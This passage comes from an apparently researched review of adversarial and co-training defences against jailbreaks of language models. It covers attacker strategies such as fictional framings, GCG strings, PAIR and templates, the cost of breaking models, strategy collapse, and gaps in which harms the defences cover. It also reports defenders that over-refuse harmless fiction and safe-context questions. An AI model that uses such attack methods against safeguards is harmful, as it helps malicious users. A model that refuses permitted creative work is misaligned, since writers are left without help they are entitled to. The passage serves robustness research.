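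The results for Llama3.1-8B were more mixed. PAIR's success rate fell from 42.5% to 9.1%, but DAN's fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The model answered 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, yet the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are written to resemble jailbreaks, while XSTest's are short questions containing alarming words, so a developer who tested only one kind could easily misjudge how often the trained model refuses harmless requests.

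### How much the learning attacker contributes

A defender may improve because its opponent learns, or just because it practises on many disguised requests. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training the attacker to produce prompts in the right format but not to get better at jailbreaking. The attack success rate on HarmBench barely changed, at 5.1% compared with 4.7% when the attacker learned. But it rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN.

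Other parts of the method mattered more. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, the success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%. The researchers had kept training stable by generating training text with a running average of recent weights, and when they used only the latest weights, the rate rose to 49.5%. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam may therefore come more from better judging and steadier training than from the quality of the attacks.

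Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks complied with 50.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, while one trained through self-play complied with 37.2%. On DAN the rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. In a version without extra training on ordinary conversation, self-play training took 44% to 48% longer. A learning attacker seems to help, but the benefit varies a good deal between tests.

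Self-RedTeam's main advantage may be that it causes little over-refusal. Liu and colleagues found that Llama3.1-8B answered 92.4% of harmless XSTest questions before training, 94.8% after Self-RedTeam and 0.4% after latent adversarial training. The last figure probably overstates how much over-refusal latent training usually causes, since Hu and colleagues found that a latent-trained Llama3-8B answered 44%. Both results still support also training the defender on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

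### Training against a stronger attacker

If co-training works because the attacker finds the defender's weaknesses, a better attacker should produce a better defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), using a method called AdvGRPO. The method is named after GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

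Training starts with the attacker alone, against the fixed model GPT-4.1. The researchers found that, without this head start, the defender soon dominates, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Attacker and defender then take turns, with ten training steps each. The researchers trained the same Qwen2.5-7B defender against attackers of two sizes:

| Attacker used in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
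|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender on all four tests of harmful prompts, but the evidence is fairly weak because each result comes from a single training run. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full method three times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 5.4 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. The ten-point improvement on WildJailbreak is probably real, but the improvement on DAN is well within the variation between runs. The defender also refused 11.2% of the harmless prompts after training against the larger attacker, compared with 4.4% after training against the smaller one, so some of the improvement may just reflect a greater tendency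 to refuse prompts in general.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers skipped the attacker's head start, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, although the three runs without it varied widely.

A strong attacker needs skill as well as willingness. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on only 14.1% of requests against GPT-4.1. Training raised the success rate of a Qwen attacker with 14 billion parameters from 23.3% to 79.1% using a single message, and a version trained for conversations reached 90.0% using up to five messages. Other researchers train such attackers only to evaluate finished defences.

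The XSTest scores for AdvGRPO and AdvGame aren't directly comparable because they come from separate evaluations. AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of the benchmark's harmless questions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list 81.2% for AdvGame, a figure they took from Paulus and colleagues. The original Qwen model answered 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation but only 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues'. Relative to these baselines, neither method changed over-refusal on XSTest by much when it used a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

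### Heavy refusal of fiction

The choice of harmless examples matters as much as the choice of attacks. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker without showing it any jailbreaks, so that it had to discover them by trial and error. Its reward is a product:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor is high when the defender gives a specific and convincing answer, and the second is high when that answer serves the original request. If an attacker swaps the harmful request for a harmless one and scores 0.9 on the first factor and 0.1 on the second, the average would still be 0.5, but the product is 0.09.

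The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, was hard to train with GRPO because it refused nearly every plain harmful request and complied with nearly every successful rewrite. Most groups of answers therefore scored about the same and provided little training signal. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. The researchers then collected its best refusals, wrote more where it had produced none, and fine-tuned the model on these refusals and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

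They tested the result against five kinds of attack not used in training. They scored responses with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one cycle of attack and defence, and to 0.115 after three. On requests from JailbreakBench, the score after one cycle fell from 0.509 to 0.128 for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation, but only from 0.705 to 0.565 for PAIR. Translating the requests into languages with little training data became slightly more effective, and the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

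A controlled comparison supports the use of a learned attacker. The researchers repeated the same defender training with attacks from PAIR in place of their own attacker's. On requests from the BeaverTails dataset, this reduced PAIR's score from 0.629 to 0.080, while CHASE reduced it only to 0.451. But the score for persuasion-based attacks barely changed, from 0.472 to 0.477, while CHASE reduced it to 0.241. Training on one familiar attack gave strong protection against that attack but little against most others. Training on a mixture of several familiar attacks would have been a stronger baseline to compare with CHASE.

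The cost was high. After the first cycle, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. Each type below has 25 questions:

| Type of harmless question | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
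| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in subjects such as mathematics and science.

The pattern of refusals follows from the training data. The attacker had learned to use fictional framings, which worked, and the harmless examples were ordinary, undisguised requests, so a defender could do well in training by treating a fictional setting as a sign of harm. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a sensible trade-off, since most jailbreaks shared online involve some kind of pretence. That might be acceptable in a product with no use for fiction. In other products, an attacker can switch to another framing once fiction stops working, while novelists and game designers continue to get refusals.

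### Attackers that settle on a few tricks

AdvGRPO's attacker also came to rely on fiction, almost always presenting harmful requests as part of a thriller or crime novel and varying only the phrasing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by rewarding less predictable word choices. The attacks then shared fewer phrases, and their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, but nearly all of them still placed the request in a fictional or professional scenario. A second technique kept word choice varied without reducing success, but it also left the dominant strategy unchanged. The strategy persists because the reward reinforces whichever framing works best and does not reward finding another. The researchers suggest that this narrow range of strategies may explain why their defender remained weak against DAN.

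In November 2026, Tava reproduced the narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The experiment paired a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a different defender, Phi-4-mini, in three separate runs of 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava used a text encoder to turn each attack into a list of numbers, measured the average distance between the eight, and compared it with the average for the untrained attacker.

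By the end, diversity had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, while success kept rising. At the start, the attacker's first attempt worked on at most 4% of requests against the original defender. After 12 rounds, it worked on 85%, 58% and 77%. Hypothetical and fictional framings made up 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% at the end.

Part of the measured fall in diversity occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and the encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity still fell, but only to between 0.68 and 0.72. The attackers also varied in how much they relied on one family of attacks. One run finished with 79% of its successes in the hypothetical family, while another split its successes fairly evenly among four families. Tava stopped training after looking at interim results,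 which makes the error ranges too narrow. It also never scored the attackers on the held-out requests, one set of which excluded chemical and biological harms.

Tava had no run with a frozen defender to compare, so those results cannot show that co-training caused the narrowing. Other evidence suggests that a frozen defender makes the problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran their detailed diversity experiment against a fixed GPT-4.1. The common factor is a reward for success alone. A defender that keeps learning can counteract the narrowing by making an overused tactic stop working, but only if it learns fast enough. In Tava's runs it did not, and the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from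 about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three.

### Strategy collapse and forgetting

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, also published in November 2026, treat this narrowing as one of two linked failures. They call it strategy collapse. To measure it, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, which gives 120 cells. If $p$ is the distribution of attacks over the cells, the attacker has collapsed when

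$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120} < \tau$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The left side is 1 when every cell has the same number of attacks and 0 when they all fall into one.

The other failure is adversarial forgetting. As the attacker moves on to new tricks, the defender gets less practice against old ones and may lose its resistance to them. Yu and colleagues take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier time $t_0$ and average the change in their success rate since then:

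$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

A positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to these attacks than it was at $t_0$. This definition misses some forgetting. Suppose an attack worked 80% of the time at $t_0$, training cut that to 10%, and the rate later climbed back to 80%. $F$ would be zero even though the defender had forgotten everything it learned about the attack.

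The two failures can make each other worse. An attacker that uses only a few strategies trains the defender against only those, and a defender that forgets old attacks lets the attacker return to them.

### A reward for coverage and a memory of old attacks

Against collapse, DACE gives the attacker a coverage reward. The system keeps an archive of successful attacks and calculates how much a new attack $x$ would increase the archive's entropy:

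$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{entropy gained by adding } x}{\text{largest gain available from any cell}}\right)$$

If the grid had three cells holding 6, 3 and 1 attacks, a new attack in the emptiest cell would earn the full reward of 1. One in the middle cell would earn about 0.19, and one in the fullest cell would earn nothing. Without the division, the reward would fade as training went on, because a single attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive. An attack that fails still earns half the coverage reward, which encourages the attacker to keep trying cells where it has not yet succeeded.

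To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks from the archive into the defender's training. For each one, it counts the times $s$ that the attack has succeeded and the times $f$ that it has failed, and estimates its chance of success as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters with one success, which gives it an estimate of 2/3. A single refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2, which is still high enough to keep the attack, so a dangerous prompt isn't discarded because of one lucky refusal. By default, the counts shrink by 10% every round because old results are less informative once the defender has changed. The system then chooses attacks partly at random, favouring those with high estimates but sometimes retesting those with little data.

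Yu and colleagues trained three defenders and compared them with MAGIC, an earlier co-training method that also uses separate models. AutoDAN-Turbo, the most effective automated attack on all three original models, had these success rates on HarmBench:

| Defender | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.1% | 30.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.7% | 26.6% | 22.8% |

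DACE did better than MAGIC in all 18 combinations of defender and automated test. Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.0% of XSTest's harmless questions both before and after DACE training, and Llama3.1-8B's rate fell from 90.8% to 89.4%. The defenders' general knowledge scores hardly changed.

Because four of the research groups trained the same Qwen2.5-7B defender, it is possible to set their results on WildJailbreak side by side:

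| Method and source | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO with the larger attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% | 21.2% | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| DACE, Yu and colleagues | 70.1% | 6.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

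The original model's attack success rate ranges from about 70% to 86% because the groups used different judges, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. All four methods lowered the rate substantially, and DACE has the best combination of low compliance and low over-refusal. However, AdvGame did better against PAIR, which succeeded on 7.2% of requests after AdvGame and 17.8% after DACE, from almost identical starting rates of 45.0% and 44.4%. AdvGame has no coverage reward, so a wide range of attacks is evidently not the only way to make a defender robust.

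The evidence that DACE prevents collapse is mixed. Late in training, its attacks covered 88% of the grid's cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC. But the entropy, which Yu and colleagues use to define collapse, was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, out of a maximum of 4.79. Attacks spread evenly over about 32 cells and 29 cells would give the same values. DACE's attacker reached many more cells but used most of them rarely. The attacker also labelled its own strategies, which gave it an incentive to claim a rare one, while a separate process labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

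Tests on other models provide better evidence. Against four defenders not used in training, the untrained attacker succeeded 33% of the time. After 300 training steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 68% of the time and MAGIC's only 14%. A defender cannot learn much from an attacker that is weaker than an untrained one.

To test for forgetting, the researchers ran attackers from earlier rounds against saved versions of the DACE defender, and no attacker succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. DACE differs from MAGIC in both the attacker's reward and the defender's memory, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each contributes.

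### The edges of the grid

DACE's attacker is rewarded most for filling all 120 cells equally, and its final archive contained attacks in every one. The cells combine 10 attack styles from an earlier project on automated attacks with 12 categories of harm from the policy behind Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. The categories leave out sexual content and the abuse of code-running tools. The attacker gets no extra reward for inventing a new style or category of harm. It is also limited by its seeds, which are always requests from WildJailbreak.

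Each cell of the grid describes a single message, so Yu and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation. They used 158 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public list of known harms, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked. The success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 94.9% before training, 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE. Some of the resistance carried over to the unfamiliar format, but the attacks still succeeded on most behaviours.

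## Whether defenders keep up when attackers spend more

Even a defender model trained with DACE was usually jailbroken when an attacker could try ten multi-turn strategies on each request. More attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, so a success rate means little unless it is reported with the effort behind it. Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers by the work it takes to break them. For a language model, that work can be measured in computing, expert time or money. Redwood's 2022 result, a doubling of the time an attack took, was an early measurement of this kind. A defender who spends more can usually make a model harder to jailbreak, but attackers can spend more too.

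### Computing power on both sides

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how attack and defence each improve with computing power. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is weak by current standards, but its developers trained every size on the same text, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate.

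Most of the experiments used classification tasks instead of harmful requests. The models had to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, or pick the more helpful or more harmless of two conversations. In two artificial tasks, they had to decide whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously got right. Measuring success this way doesn't require a fallible judge, and even tiny models can do most of these tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller test on harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

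All three attacks added tokens to the text. The simplest tried random sets of ten tokens until one worked. GCG improved its ten tokens step by step, and BEAST built a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word lengths, size made no clear difference. An earlier report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, found that chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Larger Qwen models resisted harmful requests better, but they had already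 had safety training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found little connection between ability and robustness in leading models. Scores on a standard ability test explained about 10% of the variation in how often attacks from a public competition succeeded.

### What adversarial training buys

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some ordinary. They strengthened the attack, GCG, from 8 steps at the start to 64 at the end, because a fixed attack would have stopped finding failures. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts.

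Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to become equally robust, so they learned more from each adversarial example. But each round took more computation, and so did the training as a whole. Larger models' better use of examples helps when people write the attacks, as they did for Redwood, because examples are then scarce. Total computation matters more when a program generates the attacks.

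The attackers' success rose smoothly with the computing they spent, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues fitted this relation:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the success rate, and $\kappa$ is the compute used to attack one text, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model. The odds of success are $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models and tasks. Using ten times as much compute to attack multiplies the odds by $10^a$. When success is rare, the relation simplifies to $\rho \approx 10^b \kappa^a$, so using less compute makes success less likely but never reduces its probability to zero.

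On the spam task, attackers who used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, attackers with the same compute as before succeeded less than 10% of the time, so their odds of success fell from 1 to less than 1/9. If $a$ were 1, they would need at least nine times as much compute to get back to 50%. If $a$ were 2, three times as much could be enough.

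The researchers fixed the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the compute attackers needed to reach it against the compute used for adversarial training. With both on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their compute. Cryptography favors the defender far more, since adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key but creates almost no extra work for the defender.

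The defender trains the model once, but the attacker needs compute again for every new text, so the slope doesn't show which side uses more in total. When defenders used the same share of pretraining compute at each model size, attackers needed a larger share to break larger models. If that trend continued, breaking a big enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 6.7 billion parameters.

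Generating training attacks with less compute could also help the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks on a model's internal numbers, like those Xhonneux and colleagues used, might improve the slope. A fixed saving alone would reduce the compute the defender needs without changing the slope.

Defenders did worse against unfamiliar attacks, though models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker moved the GCG string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance, while some smaller ones improved only slowly. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Moving a string is a small change compared with switching from gibberish to a persuasive story, so these compute comparisons probably apply only to attacks close to the ones in training.

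### The computing needed to reach 50% risk

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much effort it takes to make a model comply with a harmful request. Its example compares a model that complies immediately with one that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

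Their main measure is the average computing an attacker has used per request by the time the attack has worked on half the requests:

$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

The attacker may take up to $\lambda$ steps on each request. $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computing used. If an attack has succeeded on 40% of requests after four steps and 55% after six, with no measurement in between, $C_{0.5}$ is the average computing used with a limit of six steps. The attacker stops working on a request once it succeeds, so easy requests add less to the average.

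The researchers tested GCG, PAIR and a set of eight ready-made templates on 200 requests from HarmBench, with up to ten steps per request. Each GCG step tries 128 candidate changes, so counting only steps would greatly understate how much compute it uses.

One set of tests used Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The prices below are in teraflops, meaning trillions of arithmetic operations:

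| Latest training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Template success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

Preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The reinforcement learning stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Both stages reduced the amount an attacker had to spend to break the model, and neither is mainly about refusal. Developers normally release the last version. An attacker using templates could break that version by spending about half as much as the version after supervised fine-tuning required. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and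 that rewards for correct answers weakened refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

In another case, safety training reduced the compute that one attack needed. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against the original and 67% against the safety-trained version, where it reached 50% with 189.0 teraflops. The other attacks needed more compute after the training. PAIR rose from 31.3 to 44.8 teraflops, and the templates rose from 21.2 to 24.5. The effects probably differed because the safety training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings. AdvGame, which also concentrated on readable attacks, was weak against GCG too.

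The compute needed to break SafeRL with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, which an average over all harms would hide. Harassment was among the categories that took the most compute and cybercrime among those that took the least, whereas preventing catastrophic compliance requires cybercrime to be the harder of the two. On cybercrime requests, attackers gained more per unit of compute against SafeRL than against the original model.

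GCG needed 20 times as much compute to attack the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the smallest one, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Most of GCG's increase therefore comes from the extra compute per step, and little comes from needing more steps.

Attackers can use less compute by searching on a small model and using the results on a large one. GCG strings found with the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests against Qwen3-8B, but further searching on the small model did not raise that rate.

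Ten steps is a short attack compared with the 128 that Howe and colleagues ran GCG for at most, so "Not reached" in the table means only that the attack did not reach 50% within a small budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, which could reach 50% on a smaller budget.

### A fresh attacker for each defence

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, cite that result as a reason to test defences against attackers trained specifically to break them. They tested a method from Irpan and colleagues (2025) on models that reason before they answer.

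Activation Consistency Training starts from the fact that a model often refuses a plain harmful request but complies with a jailbreak version of it. The method trains the model so that its internal state after reading the jailbreak matches the original model's state after reading the plain request. For a plain request $x$ and its jailbreak $x'$, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(x')[\ell,t] - h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

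where $h_0$ gives the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The two prompts may have no words in common, so the loss covers only the six or so tokens that end the user's message and open the model's reply. These are the same in both prompts. By that point the model has read the whole request but has not started to reason about it.

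Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models in this way, using about 100 pairs of requests and 100 harmless prompts for each. For comparison, they trained the same models to answer each jailbreak with the original model's response to the plain request.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, against each finished model. Unlike in co-training, the defender stayed fixed. In later rounds, the attacker received its earlier attempts along with the model's answers and their harmfulness scores. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. Activation Consistency Training cut their success rate to near zero on three of the five models. Training on answers also reduced the success rate, but much less reliably.

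Shah and colleagues also tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else. On GPT-OSS-20B, prepared injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on activations. On another benchmark, with attackers trained against each defence, the order reversed, with success rates of 57.4% after training on answers and 37.0% after training on activations. A developer who looked only at the prepared injections could have chosen the defence that trained attackers broke more often. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B well.

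The difference may come from when the model settles on a refusal. The researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. Models trained on answers often followed this reasoning and gave harmful help, while those trained on activations still refused. This fits with the activation loss applying just before the reasoning starts.

The defence lowered the models' MMLU scores by a few points. MMLU does not measure over-refusal, so the defence may have made the models less useful than those scores suggest. The attackers were all one size, had a limited training budget, and could not use the defended model's gradients. Their near-zero success is good evidence that the defence works against attackers of that kind, but it does not show how much a stronger attacker would have to spend to succeed.

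### Expert hours and dollars

For deployed systems, AISI measures how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two systems that companies released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took over 7 hours, about forty times as long. The tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the first, but the second required a new jailbreak. AISI credits such progress to several layers of defence, including refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

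The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's testers had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder also gives six hours for AISI's test of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

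OpenAI's next system card, published in July 2026, covers GPT-5.6. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours. These models are older than the GPT-6.2 Astra that Gray Swan tested. The six-hour and seven-hour figures cover different harms and systems, so they are not evidence that safeguards have stopped improving.

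The testers had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. For biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have some defences switched off so they could examine the others. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. But counting human hours leaves out much of the work, because software can do the searching. The New York Times describes testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

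The dollar cost of breaking a model varies just as much between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, compared with at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did break GPT-5.6, but its testers had unusual access, so the two results are compatible. Open-weight models are weaker still, and Davies estimated that they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model costs the least to break.

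### Raising the price or preventing failure

Pessimists hold that an attacker who moves second will always break a fixed defence. The defender has to guess at future attacks, while the attacker can study the finished defence and look for gaps. The 12 broken defences support this view, as does the fact that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Howe and colleagues add that more than a decade of research on adversarial attacks has not produced a reliable defence.

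Optimists think a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if the result is worth more to an attacker than the resources needed to exploit it. On this view, developers should make jailbreaks hard enough to deter realistic attackers. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop most people who would otherwise paste in a prompt they found online.

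Both can be right about the same model, because it may be breakable but too expensive for most people to break. They disagree more about mass harm, where a few attackers may be enough. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a crime and the price deters 99% of them. That prevents nearly all of the harm if the crime is credit card fraud. But if the crime is releasing a pathogen, the ten people who remain may be enough, and they are probably the most determined and best funded, so a price of $14,000 is unlikely to stop them if they are prepared to pay for a laboratory.

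Attacks can also become much easier after the first success. A universal jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to develop takes a minute to post online, and others can then copy it without repeating the work. That is roughly what happened with the system that AISI broke in ten minutes. Optimists reply that a company hosting its own model can keep updating its defence by blocking new jailbreaks as they appear. This works well against jailbreaks that spread widely, but less well against a group that keeps its jailbreak secret and needs only one good answer, and it does not work at all once a model's weights have been downloaded.

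Present evidence favors the optimists on well-defended hosted models and casual misuse, but favors the pessimists on open weights and well-funded groups. Such groups could afford every attack whose cost has been measured.

Even a temporary defence can give governments and companies time to strengthen rules and prepare for attacks. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach models with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models delay malicious users' access to those abilities. AISI calls the period between learning that an ability is coming and malicious users getting practical access to it the "adaptation buffer". The buffer lasts only until some model with the same ability is cheap to break, and in July 2026 two of the four leading models that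 FAR.AI tested cost less than $300 to break.

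## Whether refusal extends to kinds of harm absent from training

The success rates and measures of attack difficulty reported so far all concern harms that somebody had already thought of. A developer can make a model very hard to jailbreak for help with nerve agents, yet the model may still help with another kind of mass harm when asked plainly, because nobody trained it to refuse such requests or tested whether it would. This is the central limit of adversarial training, and most published tests do not measure it.

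### New prompts from familiar categories

Researchers often call a test "out-of-distribution" if its prompts come from a different dataset than the training prompts, but the two datasets usually cover the same harms. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against people who remove refusal from a model, uses an automatic check to keep training prompts out of the evaluation. Its training prompts come from three public datasets and cover every harm category in them. The test set still covers many of the same harms, including malware, fraud and physical harm.

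*HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training datasets overlaps with the test attacks in topic, though not in exact prompts. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety filter, 13 of the 14 harm categories listed for training also appear in a held-out test. Because the test prompts are kept out of training, a model can't pass by memorising them. The results measure how it handles new requests and new attacks, but they provide little evidence about kinds of harm that were absent from training.

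Three well-known test sets have overlapping lists of harm categories. HarmBench has seven categories, which *Overriding Safety protections of Open-source Models* (2024) lists. JailbreakBench has ten, and FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues, has ten divided into three groups.

| Kind of harm | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass harm | Chemical and biological weapons, with drugs | No separate category | Chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive |
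| Hacking | Cybercrime and intrusion | Malware and hacking | Left out |
| Crime and money | Illegal activities | Fraud; economic harm | Fraud; privacy and scams; coordinating illicit activities |
| Violence | General harm | Physical harm | Terrorism; political violence; illegal weapons |
| Harassment and falsehood | Harassment; misinformation | Harassment; disinformation | Left out |
| Other | Copyright | Sexual content; privacy; expert advice; government decisions | None |

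Hu and colleagues trained on HarmBench requests and tested on JailbreakBench, and both cover hacking, harassment and disinformation. JailbreakBench has ten categories, none of them for chemical or biological weapons. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) uses the same ten for its own test and adds an eleventh for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Having more categories does not guarantee better coverage of catastrophes. The AIR-Bench test set has 314 risk categories, but Knight and colleagues found that only five of the 20 categories tied to US law concerned national security or public safety.

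Researchers also have good reason to leave out the requests closest to catastrophe, since an attacker trained to extract weapons instructions is itself dangerous. For the test set in the November 2026 study of co-training, Tava removed the 28 chemical and biological requests from HarmBench's 200 standard ones, leaving 172. Those 28 would have been too few to measure rare failures in that category anyway.

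### Evidence for a shared mechanism

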